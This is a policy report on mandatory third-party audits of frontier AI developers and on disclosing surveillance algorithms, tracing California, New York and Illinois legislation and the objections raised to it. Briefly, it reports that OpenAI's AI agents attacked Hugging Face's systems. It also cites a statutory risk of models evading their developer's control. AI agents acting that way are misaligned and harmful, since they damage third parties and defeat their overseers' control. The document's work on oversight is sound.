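# Arguments for and against mandatory audits of AI developers and disclosure of surveillance algorithms

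## What audits and algorithm disclosure require, and the objections to them

Under a mandatory AI audit, a company that builds artificial intelligence must by law let outsiders check its systems or conduct. Algorithm disclosure means telling the public, an affected person, a court or a regulator how an algorithm works. Recent US proposals for audits mainly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most US laws on the subject define these developers as those that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Demands for disclosure more often target governments' surveillance algorithms. These are software that identifies, tracks, scores or flags people for official attention, such as a system that matches faces from street cameras or a program that ranks welfare claimants for investigation.

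The two debates have mostly run separately, but in both, one party knows how a system works while other people bear the consequences if it works badly. The party with the knowledge, whether an AI company, a police department or the vendor of a scoring program, tends to resist sharing it on much the same grounds.

### Publishing, checking and explaining

The lightest duty is for developers to publish their own account of how they handle risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to post a frontier AI framework, which is a written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. They must also post summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks, with bills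 in five US states and similar approaches abroad. California forbids developers to make materially false statements about the risks, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check what they publish against company records.

An audit is a structured check of a company or system against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. A third-party auditor comes from outside the company and has no financial stake in it, though in many proposals the company pays the auditor's fee. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) describes assessments with different degrees of independence, from a company's review of itself to verification by someone with no interest in the result. The auditor might be an ordinary private firm or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. It might also be an embedded evaluator, who works inside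 a developer's offices with access like an employee's.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable models more strictly. Third parties must verify a developer's claims about safety and security, for instance by confirming how much computing power a training run used, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities must be rigorous and "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". The access requirement rules out most outside testing as it stood at the end of 2025, when the typical evaluator had the same access as any customer. Brundage and colleagues advocate these audits but concede that the practice does not yet exist as they define it. Unlike the statutes, they define the frontier by performance, including any model no more than a year behind the best.

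A frontier AI framework describes how a company manages risk, whereas an explanation of an algorithm describes how a system arrives at its results. The public may get only an inventory. California already requires its Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, but residents can learn little from such a list about how each tool works. A fuller explanation would cover the tool's input data, the weight of each factor and the error rates. Source code would provide even more detail, though few people can read it.

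The person affected usually wants only the reason for one result. Suppose a program flags a woman's benefit claim. A published formula with forty factors does her little good if she does not know which values the agency entered for her. If the agency tells her that an outdated address raised her score, she can correct the address, but nobody else learns whether the program makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

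### Who may see what

Much of the dispute is over who gets to see the disclosed information. Because of trade secret law, a company that would never publish a document may still give it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information of almost any type is a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Publishing the information ends this protection, but showing it to someone who is bound to keep it confidential need not.

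The definition of a trade secret is broad. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, counts model architecture, training data and knowledge of what does not work among an AI company's possible secrets. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could qualify.

The public therefore tends to get a document that the company has redacted. California lets developers redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Hattingh objected that four state bills, as they stood in September 2025, included no procedure for contesting a redaction, so a company's own view of what counts as a secret would normally prevail.

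A person affected by a decision may be entitled to a detailed explanation of that decision but not of the whole system. However, that person may also be someone the system is meant to catch, and a fraudulent claimant would ask for the same explanation as an honest one.

Courts can issue a protective order, which lets named people, often lawyers and expert witnesses, inspect confidential material but forbids them to reveal it. A defendant's expert may therefore read source code that the defendant never sees. Whether that is enough is disputed in criminal cases, including those over software such as COMPAS, whose risk scores some judges consult at sentencing.

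A regulator can also receive material in confidence. California's frontier developers send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the state exempts those summaries from its public records law. But a regulator can see less than a private auditor does. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reads unredacted documents, while the attorney general receives a redacted audit report.

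Anthropic (2026), itself a frontier developer, proposes that an outside evaluator see a company's unredacted risk report, work with its most capable models and ask it questions. The evaluator could not disclose confidential information but would publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions about risk.

The public would then have a conclusion without all the evidence for it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, without intending an insult. Buck's test is whether a report's conclusion depends on facts the report leaves out. If it does, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is better only to the extent that the auditor is competent and independent.

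### Checking compliance and testing for danger

An audit of an AI developer can check the company's compliance or test its model. In a compliance audit, the auditor reads the company's frontier AI framework, then goes through decision logs and interviews staff to find out whether people followed it. An auditor testing the model might, for example, try to make it write a working cyberattack. The Illinois audits are compliance audits, which *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes as confirming that companies meet their own standards.

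A company can pass a compliance audit because its own framework promised very little. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about a New York law, argues that holding developers to their own frameworks gives them a reason to write undemanding ones. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations, asks for "an independent crash-test of the product" instead of an audit of paperwork. But a product test would not reveal whether thieves could copy the model or whether managers overruled the safety team. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole organization, partly because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

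The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an intermediate kind of work in a 2025 report. An assessor can confirm the developer's own tests by rerunning them or by checking whether they measure the right thing. A biology quiz, for example, might test textbook knowledge but be a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon. Alternatively, the assessor can use independent methods to try to break the safeguards. Buck similarly distinguishes between analyzing evidence that a company supplies and generating new facts, and suspects that the two require different skills. Buck finds it "pretty weird" that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* so often conflate them.

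The two jobs also call for different access. A compliance audit could run almost entirely on documents and interviews, but a search for dangerous abilities requires access to the model itself. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and sees only the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and its internal activity as it runs. Intermediate arrangements might let the auditor read the model's written reasoning but not its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, data and the findings of internal tests.

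### The objections

Opponents object that mandatory audits are expensive and slow innovation. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that the lightest of their four AI Assurance Levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement, and that the most thorough audits could cost several million dollars a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $600,000 is about a tenth of one percent. Opponents therefore have a stronger argument about delay, which is that releases would wait for an auditor, engineers would write documentation when they could be building, and useful products would arrive late or never.

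Owners of trade secrets object that forced publication destroys their property, because a secret loses its value once it is published. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government seizes or destroys private property, which is called a taking. Hattingh thinks the outcome of a takings challenge will probably depend on whether the company reasonably expected, when it invested, that the information would stay secret. In 2002 a federal appeals court found that Philip Morris had such an expectation, and it struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products.

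Audit and disclosure rules can also distort competition. Rivals may learn from a disclosure what a company spent years finding out, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas between them. Fixed compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. Another risk is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Established companies have the staff to help write an audit standard, and may well write one that newcomers struggle to meet.

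One objection to disclosure is that explaining how a detection system works helps people evade it. People can game a known rule by changing their behavior or data without changing what the rule is meant to detect. If cheats learn that a program flags claims from newly opened bank accounts, they will keep cheating with old accounts. AI developers have a similar worry about security, and some already withhold details of how their models might help with weapons. Auditors could also leak sensitive information. Anthropic wants any evaluator who handles a model with weakened safeguards to maintain security in proportion to the damage a theft could do.

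Finally, there may be no qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organizations can carry out rigorous assessments, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. According to Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Even good assessors face a measurement problem. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the civil liberties group CDT, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. On this view, a mandate would lead people to rely on certificates that mean little.

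### The argument for accountability

Supporters usually argue, in short, that someone independent must check the information because the party that holds it has a motive to slant it and the people that party could harm cannot check it themselves. The full argument needs a little more than that.

1. The party that holds the information has a motive to shade it.
2. The people whom the system could harm cannot check it for themselves.
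3. Someone independent can check it.
4. The checking does not cause more damage, or a greater wrong, than it prevents.

Therefore the law should require that someone independent check it.

Brundage and colleagues support the claim about motive by citing the pressure on developers to release quickly, which can lead a company to narrow its safety team's work or push for early sign-off. They add that an honest company can still fool itself, since close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. Anthropic accepts the point about its own industry, writing that "self-assessment is not enough." Government agencies have motives too, though different ones. Officials who bought a scoring program will have to defend the purchase, and the vendor wants them to renew the contract.

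People cannot check AI developers or surveillance algorithms for themselves. An audit appoints someone to check for them, while disclosure tries to enable them, their lawyers, or journalists and researchers acting on their behalf to check. An objection can therefore be strong against one and weak against the other.

The shortage of standards and auditors is a reason to doubt that anyone independent can do the checking. Regulatory capture is another, because a captured auditor or regulator is independent in name only. The rest of the competition objection and the objection about innovation and cost are about the harm that checking does. The evasion objection is also about harm, but it is stronger against publishing a formula, which anyone trying to cheat could read, than against a confidential inspection, where only a few people might leak it.

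The property objection also bears on the claim that checking does no greater wrong than it prevents. Even a company that accepts that disclosure would do the public more good than harm could insist that the government pay for the trade secrets it destroyed. Trade secrecy is also part of the reason people cannot check for themselves, as supporters of disclosure often point out.

None of the five objections directly denies that developers have a motive to shade the truth. The closest to a denial is the observation that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the findings of its 2025 act, but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

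## California's dropped audit requirement, from SB 1047 to SB 53

California legislators have twice put an outside audit requirement into a frontier AI bill, but neither requirement became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In 2025, legislators removed the requirement from the second, SB 53, about eight weeks after adding it, and Newsom signed the bill. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that it would slow innovation and drive companies out of the state, and critics of audit proposals have made the same argument ever since.

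### The audit clause in SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It would also have applied to companies that spent more than $10 million to fine-tune such a model (train it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required these developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

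SB 1047 would also have required each developer to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor would have read unredacted documents and reported on what the developer had done to comply, where it had fallen short, and whether the managers in charge of compliance had the power to do their job. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. Auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly would have faced civil penalties.

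SB 1047 would have required a more demanding audit than most later bills proposed. Auditors would have checked whether a developer complied with the statute, including the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm, and not only with its own safety plan. But reasonable care is a vague standard that courts usually apply after something has gone wrong. Auditors would have had to apply it in advance to a technology with few settled practices.

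The timetable made this harder. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047*, proposed adding audits that would begin in 2028. The final bill moved the start to 2026, but the California Legislature gave the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2027 to issue its first regulations. Auditors in the first year would have had only "best practices" to follow, and the field had hardly any.

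### What the opponents wrote

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21, a week before the bill passed the Assembly. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, predicted that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Kwon wanted Congress to act instead. He argued that only a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

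Investors made similar predictions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) warned of severe unintended consequences for California's economy and pointed to the more than 4,200 AI start-ups in the state that had raised money since 2020. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

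Meta, which published the weights of its main models, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would discourage open release. This was the most serious version of the innovation objection, because the bill could have hurt many start-ups this way even though it covered almost none of them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and alter the model, and the company cannot take the copies back. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, explains that the original developer would have stayed responsible for a version that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. A cautious company might therefore have kept its weights private. Start-ups that could never afford a $100 million training run would then have lost the free models they were building on.

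Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", PYMNTS reported. This fairly answered Kwon, who mainly objected that the wrong legislature was acting, but it did little to address the argument about open release, which targeted particular provisions.

The bill's text answers part of that argument. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer still controlled, so no company would have had to switch off a model that other people were running on their own machines. A developer that broke the law could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, or up to $10 million if the compute cost $100 million, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would still have had a duty of care for altered copies, however, and Meta had reason to worry about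 it.

The argument that the bill would directly burden start-ups was much weaker. Few if any of the 4,200 companies that the NVCA counted could have spent $100 million on training one model. Regulators also could not have extended the bill to them later. From 2027 the agency could have changed the bill's computing-power threshold, but the bill itself fixed the $100 million minimum and let it rise with inflation.

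Anthropic, which trains frontier models, cautiously came round to the bill after a series of amendments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to a news report carried by techyes, *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom*.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 for reasons that had little to do with auditors. The Assembly privacy committee reprinted much of his veto message the next year in its analysis of Wiener's second bill, *SB 53* (2025). Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, in which case the law would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for how people use a model, so a large model would face stringent standards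 even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that a California-only law might be justified, but only if it was based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

The investors feared that the bill would burden small companies, while Newsom feared that it left out dangerous small models. Any change that addressed Newsom's concern would have brought cheaper models under the law and so raised costs for the companies the investors were defending.

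The complaint about high-risk settings also seems misplaced, because SB 1047 was aimed at dangers such as help with a biological weapon, which a general-purpose chatbot could give to anyone with an account. The complaint makes sense for software that screens job applicants or sets bail, where the harm depends on who uses it and for what.

### Trust but verify

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out what California should do. Its leaders were Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, endorsed no particular bill but promoted a principle of "trust, but verify", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Under this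 principle, developers would publish what they knew about the risks of their models, and outsiders would check it.

The experts argued that outside checks are needed even when companies are honest, because a company can only disclose what it knows, and the developers of a new and complex technology do not fully understand its risks. In passages the Assembly committee quoted, the experts said that thousands of outside testers could examine models on a scale that no internal team could match. These testers would also have more varied backgrounds and no commercial ties. The experts cited the energy industry, whose internal studies had predicted grave harms decades before governments acted, and thought independent assessment could have led to better policy.

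Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a smaller measure on whistleblowers and public computing. On July 9, 2025, Wiener expanded it to require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but left out audits. A week later, the Assembly committee pointed out that this meant trusting developers without verifying what they reported, and Wiener agreed to amendments that added an annual independent audit.

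The new clause was less strict than the old one. Auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The developer would have kept the full report and sent the attorney general a high-level summary. The public would have seen information from the summary only in anonymized and aggregated form. Starting in 2030, the requirement would have applied to developers with annual revenue above $100 million.

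The long delay was a concession to the shortage of qualified auditors. Illinois later faced the same objection when it made audits mandatory. The committee thought the law could fix the shortage. Few firms will train AI auditors while nobody has to hire them, so a mandate would create demand, and the delay would give firms four years to meet it. The committee also made the familiar argument that developers should not audit themselves, just as students do not grade their own exams.

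The committee relied too heavily on the experts' report, which supports outside checking in general but gives much less support to the compliance audit that the committee put in the bill. The experts were mainly describing testing by large numbers of outsiders, and one firm hired to check paperwork would lack their numbers and variety. Its independence would also be doubtful, because the developer would select and pay it, and the experts valued "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers".

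### What was left in September

The audit clause was gone by the time the Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12. The vote was 59 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The revenue threshold for the main duties had also risen from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. By July, two business groups opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless it was amended.

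The cost of the audits and the lack of auditors do not easily explain why the audit requirement was deleted. Neither would have been a problem for at least four years, and the legislature could have repealed or postponed the requirement if auditors were still lacking by 2030.

Newsom signed the bill on September 29. Besides requiring developers to publish a frontier AI framework, the law creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. The Governor of California (2025) also highlighted a yearly review in which the Department of Technology recommends updates. The law keeps a trace of the audit idea by requiring developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, though they can comply by disclosing that they involved none.

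### The same deletion in New York

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill required independent audits, and the Assembly committee in California cited it as a reason to add them to SB 53. But the version that became law in 2026 has no audit requirement. The maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

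State senator Andrew Gounardes tried to restore the audits in May 2026 with the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, has the same text. Both bills would require each large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year to assess whether the developer had followed its own framework. The bills would not stop a developer from writing an undemanding framework, but they otherwise improve on California's deleted clause.

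For instance, the verifier would read the unredacted documents and report whether the developer's redactions were lawful. The verifier would also report any public statement by the developer about catastrophic risk that conflicted with the findings. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary.

To deal with the shortage of auditors, the bills would phase in the standards for auditors but not the duty to be audited. Until 2029 a developer could hire anyone, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that it could hire only auditors that a state office had accredited for their expertise and their handling of conflicts of interest. The office could also bar an auditor's employees from working for a developer for some time after they left the auditor. Developers would still choose and pay their auditors, but they could not make the fee depend on the result.

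### What an audit would cost

The letters against SB 1047 predicted large economic effects, but the audit fee itself is small for any company these laws cover. The table uses the rough estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with $600,000 for the lightest audit and an assumed $3 million for a thorough one. The last row shows a start-up that none of the laws or bills would cover.

| Annual revenue | $600,000 audit | $3 million audit |
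|---|---|---|
| $500 million (SB 53 as signed) | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| $100 million (SB 53 in July 2025) | 0.6% | 3% |
| $5 million (a start-up) | 12% | 60% |

The objection is right about small companies, because a start-up with $5 million in revenue could not sensibly pay for even the lightest audit. That is a good reason to have a threshold, as every version of the California and New York bills did, but a poor argument against auditing the companies above it. SB 1047 used training cost instead of revenue, with a similar result, since $600,000 is 0.6 percent of a $100 million training run.

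However, the fee estimates don't cover most of what companies worry about. Engineers and lawyers would have to prepare for the auditor, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much time that would take. An audit report that lists violations would also give the attorney general evidence to begin a case against the developer. Fees might rise well above the estimates if several developers had to hire from the same few qualified firms.

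Delay could cost more than all of these. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week. If a new model accounts for a tenth of its sales, a week's delay postpones nearly $1 million of revenue, more than the lightest audit costs. Some of that revenue would only arrive later, but some would be lost to competitors.

An audit delays a release only if the release has to wait for it. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but it did not make release conditional on the auditor's approval. SB 53's audit clause would not have delayed releases either. Other parts of SB 1047 could have, because developers had to assess a model before releasing it and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk. The innovation objection was therefore reasonable against parts of SB 1047, especially its effect on open models, but it gave legislators little reason to remove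 the audits from SB 53.

California never required audits, so the prediction that companies would leave the state if it did remains untested. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), notes that AI has advanced strikingly in the year since SB 53 became law. This suggests that duties to publish and report do not stop progress, though most supporters of audits would like to make a stronger claim.

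### California's second thoughts in 2026

The Carnegie report is broadly favorable to SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues call it a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy, and say California now needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears about serious incidents. They also say the law's approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. That seems generous, since the bill lost its audit requirement before it reached the governor. The writers are well informed but not detached. One of them, Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group that proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic.

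In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on auditors that began to close part of the gap in verification. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

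Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements", but these apply to the auditors, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the SB 813 framework voluntary. In 2025, the Assembly committee proposed creating demand for auditors first and waiting for them to appear. California is instead setting standards for auditors before it requires developers to hire them.

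OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, Xinhua reported. The company had also asked for federal rules in 2024, and a voluntary framework imposes no burden on it, so this is a smaller reversal than it appears. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws even though neither mandated audits, because state standards for auditors would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

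On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that wrote the 2025 audit clause, introduced a much stronger bill. Her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) starts with a weakness in SB 53. It was unclear whether the law required anyone to report that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what the public knew about this and similar incidents came from the companies' voluntary accounts.

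The ASSURE Act, or AB 1, would place embedded evaluators inside any developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The state would assign the evaluators, so developers could not choose lenient ones. The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet, which SB 53's revenue test misses. For a developer at the threshold, a $3 million evaluation would equal 3 percent of the research budget, though evaluators who stay all year could cost more.

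Delay is a more serious objection to this bill than to either of the earlier audit clauses. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). An evaluator who already knows the company might work faster than an auditor who visits once a year, but nobody has tried this arrangement under a state mandate. Congress may also act first, since a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

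State senator Josh Becker introduced a companion bill, SB 27, on the same day. As Newsweek describes it, developers would publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers, subject to independent verification. The state could then limit how much of it went to frontier research. Becker wants the state to be able to slow AI development deliberately when safety work falls behind, whereas opponents of SB 1047 had warned that regulation would slow it as a side effect.

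## Illinois's law requiring annual audits

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York had dropped similar requirements. Opponents repeated the warnings about cost and lost investment that California had heard, but they mainly objected that nobody was yet qualified to do the audits and that no standards existed for them.

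### What the auditor checks

The law covers frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later. The duty to publish a frontier AI framework starts on the same day.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

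The auditor checks compliance only with Section 10 of the Act. Under that section, a developer must publish and follow a framework, summarize its risk assessments with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. A company that hid an incident from the state could therefore get a clean audit report, unless its framework had promised to report such incidents.

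The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", lists any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have the power to do their job. The auditor must also describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot hire a firm if either has a financial interest in the other, and it cannot make the fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act does not name those standards or set up a license for auditors.

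Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can make them read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact on the same grounds as one in California, and must likewise explain what it removed. It makes these redactions after the auditor has finished, so no outsider checks them. The two state offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too.

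Only the attorney general can enforce the audit requirement. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act does not penalize careless or dishonest auditors, whom California's SB 1047 would have fined.

### Eight days of amendments

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first version of the audit clause on May 11, 2026, in an *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and replaced it on May 19 with a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). The second version became law.

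| | May 11 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Standard for the audit | Best practices | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier safety experts |
| Auditor's independence | No rule beyond being a third party | No financial interest either way, and no fee tied to the result |
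| Failings to report | Any instance of noncompliance found | Material deviations |
| What state officials may see | The report, with only the redactions federal law requires | The report, with the developer's redactions |

Most of these changes addressed reasonable concerns about who the auditors would be and how they would handle secrets. The change to what officials may see is harder to defend. As signed, the Act gives the state no right to demand an unredacted audit report, even though it exempts any such report in the state's possession from public records requests. The attorney general could therefore have read one without making it public.

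### One company's first audit

A hypothetical developer has a model above the computing threshold and revenue of $600 million in 2026 and $800 million in 2027. In January 2027 it files a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency and pays its share of the cost of administering the law. It then spends much of the year looking for an auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests considering firms that already audit cybersecurity, and the developer finds one that has two former AI safety researchers under contract. Neither company owns a stake in the other, and they agree on a fixed fee.

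On January 1, 2028, the company publishes its framework. In it, the company promises that staff will test the final version of every model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and that a safety officer can delay a release. The auditors arrive in February and read the unredacted documents in a room at the company's offices, where they must leave their notes each evening.

The company releases a new model in June and publishes a summary of its risk tests. The auditors compare the summary with the test logs and find that staff ran the biology test in April, engineers trained the model further in May, and nobody repeated the test. The company says the extra training affected only the model's tone. The auditors report a material deviation, include the company's explanation, and recommend repeating the test after any further training. They also find from emails that the safety officer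 learned the release date two days beforehand, which left little time to object.

The company receives the report on September 1 and has until October 1 to publish it. The company removes the details of the biology test, citing public safety. The attorney general reads the redacted copy and can sue for up to $1 million because the company did not follow its own framework. A slower company might publish nothing until 2029, because the Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report.

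The Act does not require auditors to question the model about pathogens or judge whether the biology test was any good. It grants them access to "materials", which does not clearly entitle them to interview anyone. That could be a serious gap. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

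### Support in the legislature and the industry

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill had sponsors from both parties. Edly-Allen argued in a statement in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the state should have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

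The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. According to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), OpenAI preferred national standards, but its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said that without federal action, state laws like this one were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". Capitol News Illinois reported that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to aim for such a standard.

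Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's chief House sponsor, took the companies' support as a sign that they were able and willing to comply. Their support is some evidence of this, because they would have to find the auditors. But a $3 million fine would hardly affect companies of that size, and OpenAI had another reason to support the bill, because it wanted similar rules in several states.

### The trade associations' letters

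NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, raised the most detailed objections. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told a House committee that no one had written auditing standards for frontier AI safety, and that the field had no recognized certification, licensing or oversight. Bos said developers would face fines of up to $3 million unless they found "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards".

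Bos anticipated the reply that the market would adjust by 2028, but argued that the problem was more fundamental than a lack of time because the bill gave nobody the job of developing a method or certifying auditors. Bos is right that the text assigns neither task. The Act requires the emergency management agency to set up systems for reporting incidents and to write yearly reports, but it does not tell the agency, or anyone else, to write standards for audits.

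The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill on similar grounds. It wanted the state to establish whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how to keep their work consistent, and whether they needed a license. It pointed to Virginia, which has told a state department to study whether independent verification organizations are feasible before requiring anything. The CCIA warned that without this groundwork, audits could become "process for process's sake".

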